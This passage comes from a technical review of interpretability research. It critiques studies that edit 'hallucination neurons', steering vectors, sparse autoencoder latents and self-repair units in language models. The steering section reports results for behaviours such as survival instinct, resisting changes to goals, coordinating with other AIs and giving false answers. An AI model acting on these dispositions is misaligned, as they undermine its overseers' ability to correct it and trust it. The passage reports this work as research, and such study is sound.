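Multiplying a neuron's activation by 4 adds three times its original value, whereas zeroing it subtracts that value once. If harm grew with the square of the change, quadrupling a neuron would do nine times as much damage as zeroing it, whatever the neuron normally does. A correct title is also a specific string of words, so a large disturbance can easily make a right title wrong but will rarely make a wrong one right. With the title neurons at four times their usual activation, the model also got none of the authors and only 2.4% of the DOIs right, although nearly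 all its references were still well formed.

Multiplying random neurons by 4 would show how much of this is general damage, but Chen and colleagues only zeroed the random neurons. Their statistical test doesn't settle the matter either, because it treats the five fields as five observations. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/32, or 0.031, and it gives that value whenever all five fields change in the predicted direction. Amplifying the selected neurons and zeroing the random ones both gave p = 0.031.

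Comparing factors 0 and 2 is fairer because they change each activation by equal amounts in opposite directions, so damage that depends only on the size of the change largely cancels out. Zeroing the neurons gave higher accuracy than doubling them for titles (by 9.6 points), authors (10.4), years (5.9) and DOIs (7.8), but lower accuracy for venues (by 3.8). The average gap of 6.0 points is about twice its standard error if the references are independent. That assumption is optimistic because each prompt produced five references. The result modestly supports the direction rule and is more informative than the collapse at a factor of 4.

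The neurons also affected other fields. Quadrupling the DOI neurons lowered DOI accuracy to 38.1% but raised accuracy in all four other fields, including years (from 48.5% to 57.7%) and venues (from 41.2% to 52.6%). Author accuracy rose to 23.7%, the same as when Chen and colleagues zeroed the author neurons. Either the DOI neurons help with some parts of a reference and harm others, or chance alone can produce changes as large as the reported benefits of suppression.

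### Interventions with almost no effect

The study *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* covered a wider range of questions: general trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and vulnerabilities in code. The researchers labelled each answer by comparing it with the dataset's answer, then trained a sparse probe for each domain in five models. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on new questions from the same domain, but only 0.563 on other domains.

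The intervention scaled the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three of the models, on 200 new questions per domain. Zeroing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), which is about seven more wrong answers out of 3,600 if every model answered every question. Scaling them by 3 changed the rate by −0.0006. Scaling random neurons had an average effect of about zero at every factor.

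Five of the six domains offered a fixed set of options, and the model always gave the one it rated most likely, so an edit could shift the probabilities noticeably without changing the answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a practical benefit from this edit than against a causal role for the neurons.

Some probes scored well below 0.5 on a new domain, so neurons that predicted errors in one domain predicted right answers in another. In Nemotron 4B, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements, though the moral test set had only 66 examples. Someone following the direction rule would suppress neurons for one task and amplify the same ones for the other. Both tasks have two possible answers, which may explain the reversal. If the model errs mostly by answering "yes" in one task and "no" in the other, a neuron that responds to "yes" would predict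 errors in the first and right answers in the second, even if it had nothing to do with truth.

Vankadaru and colleagues studied four models on medical questions with multiple-choice or yes/no answers. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt and used them to detect errors, with AUROCs from 0.77 to 0.86. They then tested interventions on the selected neurons using a held-out fifth of the data. These interventions changed the models' output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. The targeted edit didn't differ significantly from its controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Stronger edits didn't make correct answers more or less likely.

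Some of these comparisons had little chance of detecting an effect because the held-out data contained fewer than 50 errors. The measure also records how far the output moved but not whether it moved towards the right answer, so a clear advantage over random neurons would have shown that the selected neurons influence the output, but not that suppressing them makes it more accurate.

Another problem is that the neurons may be detecting which dataset a question came from rather than factual errors. BioMistral, one of the four models, got about 60% of the questions in two exam datasets wrong, but only 4.5% in a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. Based on the published counts, a predictor using only a question's dataset would have an AUROC of 0.72 for BioMistral, 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA. The probes scored 0.81, 0.80 and 0.77. Within the two exam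 datasets, where the source doesn't help predict errors, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA scored only 0.58 to 0.61.

The problem in the earlier example of the history and science neurons also occurs in real data. A neuron that distinguishes exam questions from questions about papers will rank highly as a predictor of errors, but changing it is unlikely to correct any of them. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception because predicting errors from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of only 0.67, while the probe reached 0.86 overall and at least 0.79 within each exam dataset. Its neurons probably reflect something about individual questions, yet intervening on them had no reliable effect either.

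Editing a whole layer was no more successful. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. At one layer, and only at the position just before the answer, they added a multiple of the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. No wrong answer became right at any of three strengths in either direction, so choosing the wrong sign can't explain the result. Each model had between about 180 and 450 wrong answers, and even a random edit might be expected to correct a few of them. The edit may therefore have been too weak or too brief to change many answers, a possibility that Roy and colleagues also raise.

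### Lower accuracy in both directions

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, the researchers followed Gao and colleagues' sampling and probing more closely but kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, positive or negative. They then measured accuracy on 500 new questions, repeating each test with five random seeds.

Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 0.496 to 0.472. The researchers interpret this statistically significant drop as confirmation that the neurons causally control false answers. The drop suggests that the neurons affect the answers, but suppressing a cause of false answers should have raised accuracy. The significance test also compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy too.

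Doubling the same neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 0.490. A first-order effect would have raised accuracy in one case and lowered it in the other. Most of the measured effect must therefore have another cause, such as general disturbance of the model.

A second test used seven neurons in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model, on biomedical questions. Accuracy fell from 0.486 to 0.477 when the neurons were zeroed and to 0.467 when they were doubled, while the random control scored 0.504, higher than the unedited model. Doubling was better than zeroing by 1.8 points (nine of 500 questions) in the first test but worse by 1.0 point (five of 500) in the second. The researchers did not check whether the edits harmed the model's general abilities, and they call this the most important next test.

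### Many sets of neurons predict the same errors

The same study shows how loosely the data determine which neurons a sparse probe selects. Suppose two neurons always have the same CETT value. The probe's prediction then depends only on the sum of their weights. If both weights are positive, so does the penalty,

$$\lambda(|\theta_1|+|\theta_2|)$$

Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally good. When two neurons are similar but not identical, which one the probe keeps depends on small accidents in the training data. With a penalty on squared weights, training instead spreads the weight over both neurons, because the sum of squares is 1 for the first two choices and 0.5 for the third.

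Of the 22 neurons that the researchers selected on three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers refitted the probe on resampled data, the resulting sets had an average overlap between 0.45 and 0.69, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either set. When they switched to a squared penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained, and on one dataset none did.

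*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* reports a similar problem when only the random seed changes. The sets of selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.467, meaning that two sets of equal size would share about 64% of their neurons. Chen and colleagues reduced this instability by keeping only neurons that the probe selected repeatedly, but a neuron can pass that test and still have close substitutes.

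Even random neurons predict errors well if there are enough of them. Vankadaru and colleagues found that 500 random neurons from the best layer of BioMistral gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best selected set. Selection helped mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, extended this comparison to neurons from every layer of three models. They ranked neurons by the absolute value of a variant of the difference in means, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector. With several thousand neurons, random sets slightly outperformed the top-ranked ones in all three models (0.829 versus 0.825 in Mistral 7B, for example).

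The ranking was somewhat informative, since probes on the lowest-ranked neurons did little better than guessing. Random sets probably did well because they cover more kinds of information, while the top-ranked neurons largely carry the same information. On TriviaQA, however, ranked sets of 4 to 256 neurons beat random sets from the same layers. Derogar Odolou and colleagues ran no interventions, so their results concern only detection.

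This redundancy makes interventions on small sets of neurons hard to interpret. Zeroing nine neurons may have no effect even if the model relies heavily on the information they carry, as with the duplicated neurons in image classifiers.

Correlated neurons can also have opposite effects. For example, two neurons may both be more active on hard questions, but one promotes a guess and the other makes guesses less likely. A sparse probe may keep either one. Suppressing the first would reduce errors and suppressing the second would increase them, so two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions because their probes chose different neurons. Changing a group of correlated neurons together, and then each one separately, would test this. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes a related control that draws the comparison neurons from those most correlated with the selected ones,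 but its authors have not yet run it.

### Sources of the disagreement

The most important difference may be the outcome measured. A neuron can make a model attempt an answer without affecting what the model knows. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. Suppressing such a neuron might make it decline 20 questions it would have got wrong and 3 it would have got right. Wrong answers would fall from 50 to 30, but accuracy would also fall, from 50% to 47%.

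Gao and colleagues' compliance measures could detect an effect like this, but the other studies could not easily do so. In the Gemma experiments, the researchers counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Multiple-choice questions make it hard to decline, and Chen and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references. The neurons could therefore contribute to false answers in the way Gao and colleagues suggest, even if suppressing them never raised accuracy. Nobody has shown that this happened, because none of the studies reports right, wrong and declined answers separately after an intervention.

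The studies also selected different neurons. Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, for which the direction rule prescribes suppression, though a positive weight does not guarantee a positive difference in means. The other three studies did not filter by sign. Zeroing a set with mixed signs suppresses some neurons that the rule would amplify, and the effects may cancel. The published CETT formula in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* also leaves out the absolute value, so for a neuron with negative activations, a higher score means a smaller contribution. Scaling that neuron down would move its score further in the direction the study associates with errors.

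The edits also ranged from seven neurons to 224, and from complete removal to fourfold amplification. Vankadaru and colleagues recorded activations before the answer, while Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues recorded them on the answer itself, and each choice has the weakness described earlier.

Only the two studies that filtered neurons by sign found results in the predicted direction, so the filter is a plausible explanation. But these studies also differ from the others in their outcomes, models and numbers of neurons, so the pattern could have other causes. The evidence for improved factual accuracy comes from one model and about 100 references per condition. A direct test would scale one model's positive-weight and negative-weight neurons separately by 0 and by 2, and do the same to random neurons.

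| Study | Labels | Where recorded | Selection and sign | Outcome | Random control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trivia answers, right or wrong in all ten samples | Answer tokens, with other tokens for contrast | Sparse probe, positive weights only | Compliance on four tests | For detection only | Compliance generally rises with the scaling factor |
| Chen and colleagues | Each field of a reference, right or wrong | Tokens of that field | Repeated sparse probe, positive weights only | Accuracy of each field | Zeroing only | Titles go from 76.3% to 82.8% at × 0 and 4.7% at × 4; results for other fields are mixed |
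| *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | Answers in six domains, right or wrong | One pass per question | Sparse probe, no sign filter | Error rate | At every strength | Error rate changes by +0.0019 at × 0 |
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Medical answers, right or wrong | End of the prompt | Ranking of single neurons, sign ignored | Size of the change in output, and correctness | Yes | Selected minus random is 0.0042 (−0.0002 to 0.0096) |
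| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Answers right or wrong in all ten samples, refusals counted as wrong | Answer tokens and other tokens | Sparse probe, no sign filter | Accuracy | Same layers | Gemma goes from 0.496 to 0.472 at × 0 and 0.490 at × 2; random neurons give 0.482 |

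## Steering with difference vectors and sparse autoencoder latents

Scaling a set of neurons by one factor works poorly when their differences in means have opposite signs. Steering with the difference-in-means vector for a whole layer avoids this problem because each entry keeps its own sign and size.

Suppose the difference is 0.8 in one coordinate of the stream, −0.4 in a second and 0.1 in a third. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 2 changes the three coordinates by 1.6, −0.8 and 0.2, and subtracting it reverses all three changes. Similarly, steering pushes the neurons behind the vector in opposite directions depending on whether their δ is positive or negative, and has little effect on those with a small δ. The researcher chooses one sign for the coefficient instead of one for each neuron, but can no longer leave out a neuron that works against the goal.

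### Contrastive activation addition

An early version of the method took the difference between a single pair of prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead, and most later work on steering vectors builds on their procedure. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers appended. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example from a dataset about impatience, in which the model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The steering vector is

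$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

where $h(x_i,y_i^+)$ is the residual stream at the answer letter when question $x_i$ ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, and $h(x_i,y_i^-)$ is the stream when it ends with the other answer. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ at every position after the prompt. They tried every layer and found that the middle ones worked best, such as layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

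Both copies contain the same question, so its subject and difficulty can't produce a difference, as they could in the earlier example with history and science questions. But the recording comes after the letter is in the text, so the vector measures how the model responds to an answer that someone else chose. We still have to test whether adding the vector changes the model's own choices.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 new questions for each. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. The last two columns show the effect of the same vectors on a general knowledge test with two options per question. The unedited model scored 0.63 on that test.

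| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | Knowledge, subtracted | Knowledge, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accepting changes to its goals | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Giving false answers | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
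| Agreeing with the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For six of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the behaviour's probability and subtracting the vector lowered it. The probability of the seventh, agreeing with the user, fell in both cases, though a drop of 0.03 on 50 questions could be chance.

Even when adding and subtracting a vector both worked, the effects often differed in size. Adding the coordination vector raised the probability by 0.17, while subtracting it lowered the probability by only 0.02. The refusal probability showed the opposite pattern, falling by 0.22 but rising by only 0.08, partly because it started at 0.78 and had little room to rise.

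Adding and subtracting the vector also had unequal effects on the knowledge scores. Subtracting it lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.06 for every behaviour except refusal, while adding it changed the score by at most 0.02. For refusal, adding the vector lowered the score instead. The researchers had scaled all the vectors to the same length, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. This weakens the comparison of factors 0 and 2 in the study of invented references, which relied on equal and opposite changes doing about equal damage.

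### Inputs that move the wrong way

These are averages over many questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions from 40 datasets in two models. They measured

$$m(x)=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)$$

which is the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They then added the vector with seven multipliers λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to $m$ against λ. The slope of this line is the steerability score. The multipliers are symmetric around zero and their squares sum to 7, so the slope simplifies to

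$$S=\frac{1}{7}\sum_k \lambda_k\, m(\lambda_k)$$

A positive score means the vector works as intended. Tan and colleagues call inputs with a negative score anti-steerable because the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on them.

The average score can be positive even when the vector moves many inputs the wrong way. Suppose that adding the vector once raises $m$ by 2 on six questions and lowers it by 1 on four others, and that the effect is proportional to λ. The average score is 0.8, but 40% of the questions are anti-steerable. If the vector instead raises $m$ by 6 on two questions and lowers it by 1 on eight, the average is 0.4, although 80% of the questions are anti-steerable.

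The score also combines the effects of adding and subtracting. If adding the vector raises $m$ by 2 for each unit of λ and subtracting it leaves $m$ unchanged, $S$ is 1. $S$ is also 1 if adding raises $m$ by 1 per unit and subtracting lowers it by the same amount. A researcher testing whether suppression works should therefore look at the negative multipliers separately.

Tan and colleagues found that in several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. The answer format accounted for some of this. In one dataset, the vector worked better when "B" was the answer that showed the behaviour, and in another it worked better when "A" was. When the options were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was usually easier.

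Such a bias can reverse the effect on some questions. Suppose the vector raises the score of the answer that shows the behaviour by 0.5 relative to the other answer, but also raises "Yes" by 1.5 relative to "No". The total effect is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 on questions where "Yes" shows the behaviour and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 on questions where "No" does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average effect is +0.5, but the vector steers away from the behaviour on half the questions.

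The bias remained even though the researchers had randomised which option showed the behaviour when they built the vectors, so an excess of one letter in the training pairs isn't the cause. In many datasets, the bias explained only a small part of the variation. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour and the questions than on the model.

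In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. They built the training pairs in seven ways, with different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction and worked examples. All seven produced a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six datasets hardest to steer, the average effect was negative for some kinds of prompt.

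These figures count any movement of $m$ in the wrong direction, however small, so they overstate how often the model's answer would change for the worse. They still show a serious problem for someone who wants to correct a particular output, because the average effect is a poor guide to the effect on that output.

The seven kinds of prompt also produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well. This can happen because, to first order, a vector's effect depends only on its component along the gradient of the score. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect although they are at right angles. A vector can therefore steer a behaviour without being the direction in which the model represents it.

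### Predicting which vectors will work

Comparing the individual differences $h(x_i,y_i^+)-h(x_i,y_i^-)$ before steering the model can show whether their average represents most of them well. It does if they point in similar directions, but differences that point in many directions largely cancel out, and their average may resemble none of them.

Braun and colleagues measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. When all the differences have length 1, this similarity equals the length of the steering vector, which is the mean of the differences. For example, two differences at right angles have a mean of length 0.71, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. Two differences that point in nearly opposite directions have a mean of length close to zero.

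Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable samples. Effects also tended to be larger and more reliable when the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector, as measured by what is essentially Cohen's d for their projections onto the vector.

Too little data is probably not the main reason for the failures. Braun found that, for most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one built from 500, and the experiments used 250 pairs. More examples would make the average more precise but would not make the individual differences more similar to each other.

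Both measures come from recordings alone. This is consistent with the proof that recordings can't determine the effect of an edit, because the proof concerns what recordings guarantee, while these results are correlations across 36 datasets in one model. Agreement also can't identify which inputs in a dataset will reverse, and it requires matched pairs. A researcher comparing a model's right and wrong answers to different questions has no individual differences to compare, and can use only the separation between the groups.

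Increasing the multiplier is a poor remedy for prompts that respond weakly to steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the answer scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. For four of the five target datasets listed, the vector that moved the most prompts in the intended direction was built from a different dataset. Even these best vectors succeeded on only 66% to 77% of prompts.

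### Latents for correct and incorrect code

Sparse autoencoder latents allow a narrower edit than a whole difference vector does. Each latent is inactive on most inputs, so changing it should, in principle, disturb less. Tahimic and Cheng tested this in Gemma 2 2B with the two latents they had chosen by firing frequency. One was active more often before programs that passed their tests, and the other before programs that failed.

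They amplified each latent by adding its direction to the residual stream at one layer. To remove it, they edited every weight matrix that adds to the stream so that none could write along that direction. As a control, they made the same edits with a latent whose activity did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

| Edit | What the direction rule predicts | Result | Control latent |
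|---|---|---|---|
| Add "correct" | Fewer errors | Fixed 4.04% of wrong programs and broke 14.66% of right ones | Not comparable in one figure |
| Remove "correct" | More errors | Broke 83.6% of right programs | Broke 19.0% |
| Add "incorrect" | More errors | Output degenerated into repeated "8" tokens | Output also degenerated |
| Remove "incorrect" | Fewer errors | Fixed 2.2% of wrong programs | Fixed 5.5% |

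Adding the "correct" direction made the model worse overall. The percentages match 11 of 272 wrong programs fixed and 17 of 116 right ones broken, which would leave 110 right programs instead of 116. The researchers had chosen the edit's strength to maximise the share of wrong programs fixed, a criterion that does not account for right programs broken.

Removing the same direction had a far larger effect than removing the control. The model probably needs a normal amount of this direction to write code at all. After the removal, it often wrote only comments or nothing, and the tokens the latent promotes most are spaces, tabs and other formatting. Amplifying such a component doesn't supply a missing algorithm, so it needn't fix many wrong programs even though removing it breaks most right ones.

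The comparison isn't entirely fair, because adding a fixed vector at one layer is a smaller intervention than blocking a direction in every layer. The control latent also came from layer 1, while the "correct" latent came from layer 16, so removing the control latent may have disrupted the model less.

The direction rule fails more clearly for the "incorrect" latent. This latent was active more often on wrong programs, but removing it fixed fewer of them than removing the control did. The researchers learned little about errors from amplifying it, because at the strength they used, even the control direction wrecked the output. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that selecting by firing frequency had not identified a latent that causes incorrect code.

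They suggest steering only when another latent predicts an error, to avoid damaging correct programs. The published figures give little support for this. That latent flagged 98.5% of wrong programs, but only 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong, and about 70% of all programs were wrong to begin with. It must have flagged nearly every program, including about 113 of the 116 correct ones, so steering only the flagged programs would be almost the same as steering all of them.

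### Why subtracting is not the reverse of adding

Some of the asymmetry arises in the last step, where the model converts its final vector into token scores. Adding a direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Subtracting it does the reverse, so subtracting a concept's direction suppresses words associated with the concept but also promotes unrelated words.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in Steerling-8B, a model they trained to form its predictions from a set of labelled concepts. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of publishing words, as intended, but also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

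Suppose the scores of "journal", "the" and "problem" are 3, 2 and 0, and the publishing direction changes them by 2, 0 and −1.5 per unit. Adding two units gives 7, 2 and −3. "Journal" becomes much more likely, and the fall in "problem" hardly matters because it was already unlikely. Subtracting two units gives −1, 2 and 3, which makes "problem" the most likely of the three.

Madsen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting only the positive part of the direction's effect on each token:

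$$\ell_t \to \ell_t - s\cdot\max(0,\,a_t)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the score of token $t$, $a_t$ is the change that one unit of the direction makes to that score, and $s$ is the suppression strength. In the example, the scores become −1, 2 and 0. This correction applies only to the final scores, but the method also subtracts the direction from earlier layers, where a similar side effect could still occur.

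A sparse autoencoder latent's activation is never negative, so subtracting its direction on an input where it is inactive pushes the residual stream into a state that the latent could not have produced. Setting the latent to zero avoids this because it changes only inputs on which the latent is active.

Amplification can fail for the opposite reason, when a signal is already as strong as the edit can make it. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) found sets of residual stream coordinates whose signs, positive or negative, were characteristic of a concept. Flipping these signs lowered the scores of the concept's words by 5 to 22 on average, depending on the model. Forcing the coordinates to take their characteristic signs had no effect, because most already had them.

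To make a model write about a concept, the researchers had to use other coordinates, chosen from the weights that convert the final vector into token scores. Adding the signs of these weights to the input of the attention layers' output step produced fluent text about the concept 60% to 77% of the time. The rankings of coordinates for detecting a concept and for producing it were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Selecting units by how well they distinguish two labels may therefore find units that are useful for suppression but poor targets for amplification.

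### One latent at several strengths

Testing one strength in each direction can still be misleading. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied both the sign and the size of the edit. One of their latents in Qwen3 1.7B was most active where the model said it had no personal thoughts or feelings. They asked the model questions about itself and counted how many of the 96 answers at each strength contained such a disclaimer.

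| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Subtracting the direction reduced disclaimers, but adding it reduced them even more. At +500, the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Only 12 of the 96 answers had varied wording and no repeated phrases, compared with 89 before the edit, so general damage may explain part of the drop in disclaimers.

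A similar latent in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner results. Subtracting 200 units of its direction reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and 88.9% of the answers stayed free of repetition. It also raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 5.6% to 100%, so subtracting a direction can introduce a new behaviour as well as weaken the old one.

Other latents followed the direction rule more closely. For one in Qwen, the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 50.0% with no edit and 98.6% at +500. The researchers also tried to use how common the behaviour already was to predict which sign would produce the main effects. This worked in only one of three models, so they recommend testing both signs.

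Their experiments also show a weakness in random controls. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted the direction of a latent linked to how the model talks about itself, then gave it unrelated requests, such as for a tomato soup recipe. The text broke down in 3 of 24 answers. Random directions of the same size caused no breakdowns in 120 answers, and the wording stayed far more varied. Directions that the model uses can evidently do more general damage than random ones, so a selected direction may have a larger effect than its control without being a specific cause of the labelled behaviour.

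## Units that oppose the output they accompany

Researchers who trace how a model's components combine to produce an output have found real units that behave much like the earlier hypothetical unit, which was most active on wrong outputs but made them less likely. The one they understand best is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

### A head that suppresses the predicted word

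When GPT-2 Small processes "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" again. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that head 7 in layer 10 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

The researchers used the head's weights to work out which tokens it attends to and how it changes their scores. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

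Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, because many of the words the head suppresses would have been wrong. But it also suppresses correct words. For example, if a sentence mentions that John and Mary went shopping, then continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "John". Several heads, known as name movers, copy "John" to the output, and the suppressing head lowers the score for "John", though not by enough to change the answer.

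An attention head has no single activation, but its attention to a word can serve as one. This head attends more to a word as the model becomes more inclined to write it. Someone comparing outputs to reduce repetition would therefore probably find the head more active before repetitions. Under the direction rule, they would suppress the head, which would make repetitions more likely. This is an inference from the mechanism, since McDougall and colleagues did not compare outputs in this way.

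### Compensation after an ablation

Opposing units also make ablations harder to interpret. When researchers remove one component, others often appear to make up for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it with two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right token's score. Its total effect also includes everything that later components do differently because of it, and researchers find it by changing the component and running the rest of the model again. The difference between the two changes is the self-repair:

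$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In the older account, later components respond to the damage. In the sentence about John and Mary, backup heads attend less to "John" while the name movers are copying it, and start copying it themselves when the name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such heads may do a job only if no earlier head has already done it.

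They also found two other sources of self-repair. The first is the model's final normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation enlarges everything that is left. This offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The second is a later neuron that partly cancels the head. If the head adds $x$ and the neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, removing the head also removes the neuron's contribution, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. McDougall and colleagues found the same effect on the name task. With the name movers gone, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, and two of these suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

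Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Rushing and Nanda concluded that it was unlikely to have a single explanation.

### A fixed opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later units were already opposing the removed component, and that ablation releases that opposition. A single ablation can't distinguish a unit that switches on after damage from one whose contribution always varies with its input, so the researchers changed the signal gradually. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each of four models, they took the one or two neurons that carried most of the true-or-false verdict and moved their activations from the value on one statement towards the value on its partner.

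They call the position along this path the dose, λ. It is 1 when the activation is unchanged, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value. Fixing the neuron at any value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the average of the two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. At each dose, the researchers measured how much another unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its activation with its value on the partner statement. The contributions fitted a straight line:

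$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 units, meaning that they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two new doses with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. A unit that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a bend. The new doses lay between the fitted ones, so the result is better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is exactly straight.

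They repeated the test on the name task, using heads that other researchers had identified. Seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup heads. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. This is good evidence that much self-repair comes from releasing existing opposition, although the study doesn't rule out units that do nothing until another component fails.

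A counterweight can still support the model's output. If $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.4, the unit contributes +0.6 when nothing is edited, so it supports the output, but less than it would without the main signal. The 52 counterweights therefore cannot all be counted as failures of the direction rule.

Some of them are, however. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one neuron's contribution was −5.7 before any edit, summed over the true and false statements of a pair. Because the researchers measured contributions by exchanging activations within pairs, each contribution is approximately

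$$E_r\approx(a_{\text{true}}-a_{\text{false}})\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_r}$$

where $F$ is the score of "True" minus that of "False". They kept only pairs that the model judged correctly, so the first factor, averaged over pairs, is the difference in means between "True" and "False" outputs. If the contribution is negative, δ and the gradient have opposite signs, which is exactly the condition for the direction rule to fail. Each of the four models had at least one such unit.

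The alignment between the main neuron's output vector and a later unit's input weights predicted the size of the slope fairly well (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82) but not its sign. Ahmad and colleagues also conjecture that steering with a truth probe pushes counterweights in the wrong direction, but they have not tested this.

### What zero, mean and resample ablation do

Ablation changes a neuron's activation by an amount that depends on the input, although researchers often treat it as simply removing a signal. Suppose one of the main neurons has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing it on the true statement lowers the activation by 3, past its value on the false one. Zeroing it on the false statement lowers the activation by 1, further from its value on the true one, so the neuron's signal for "false" becomes stronger.

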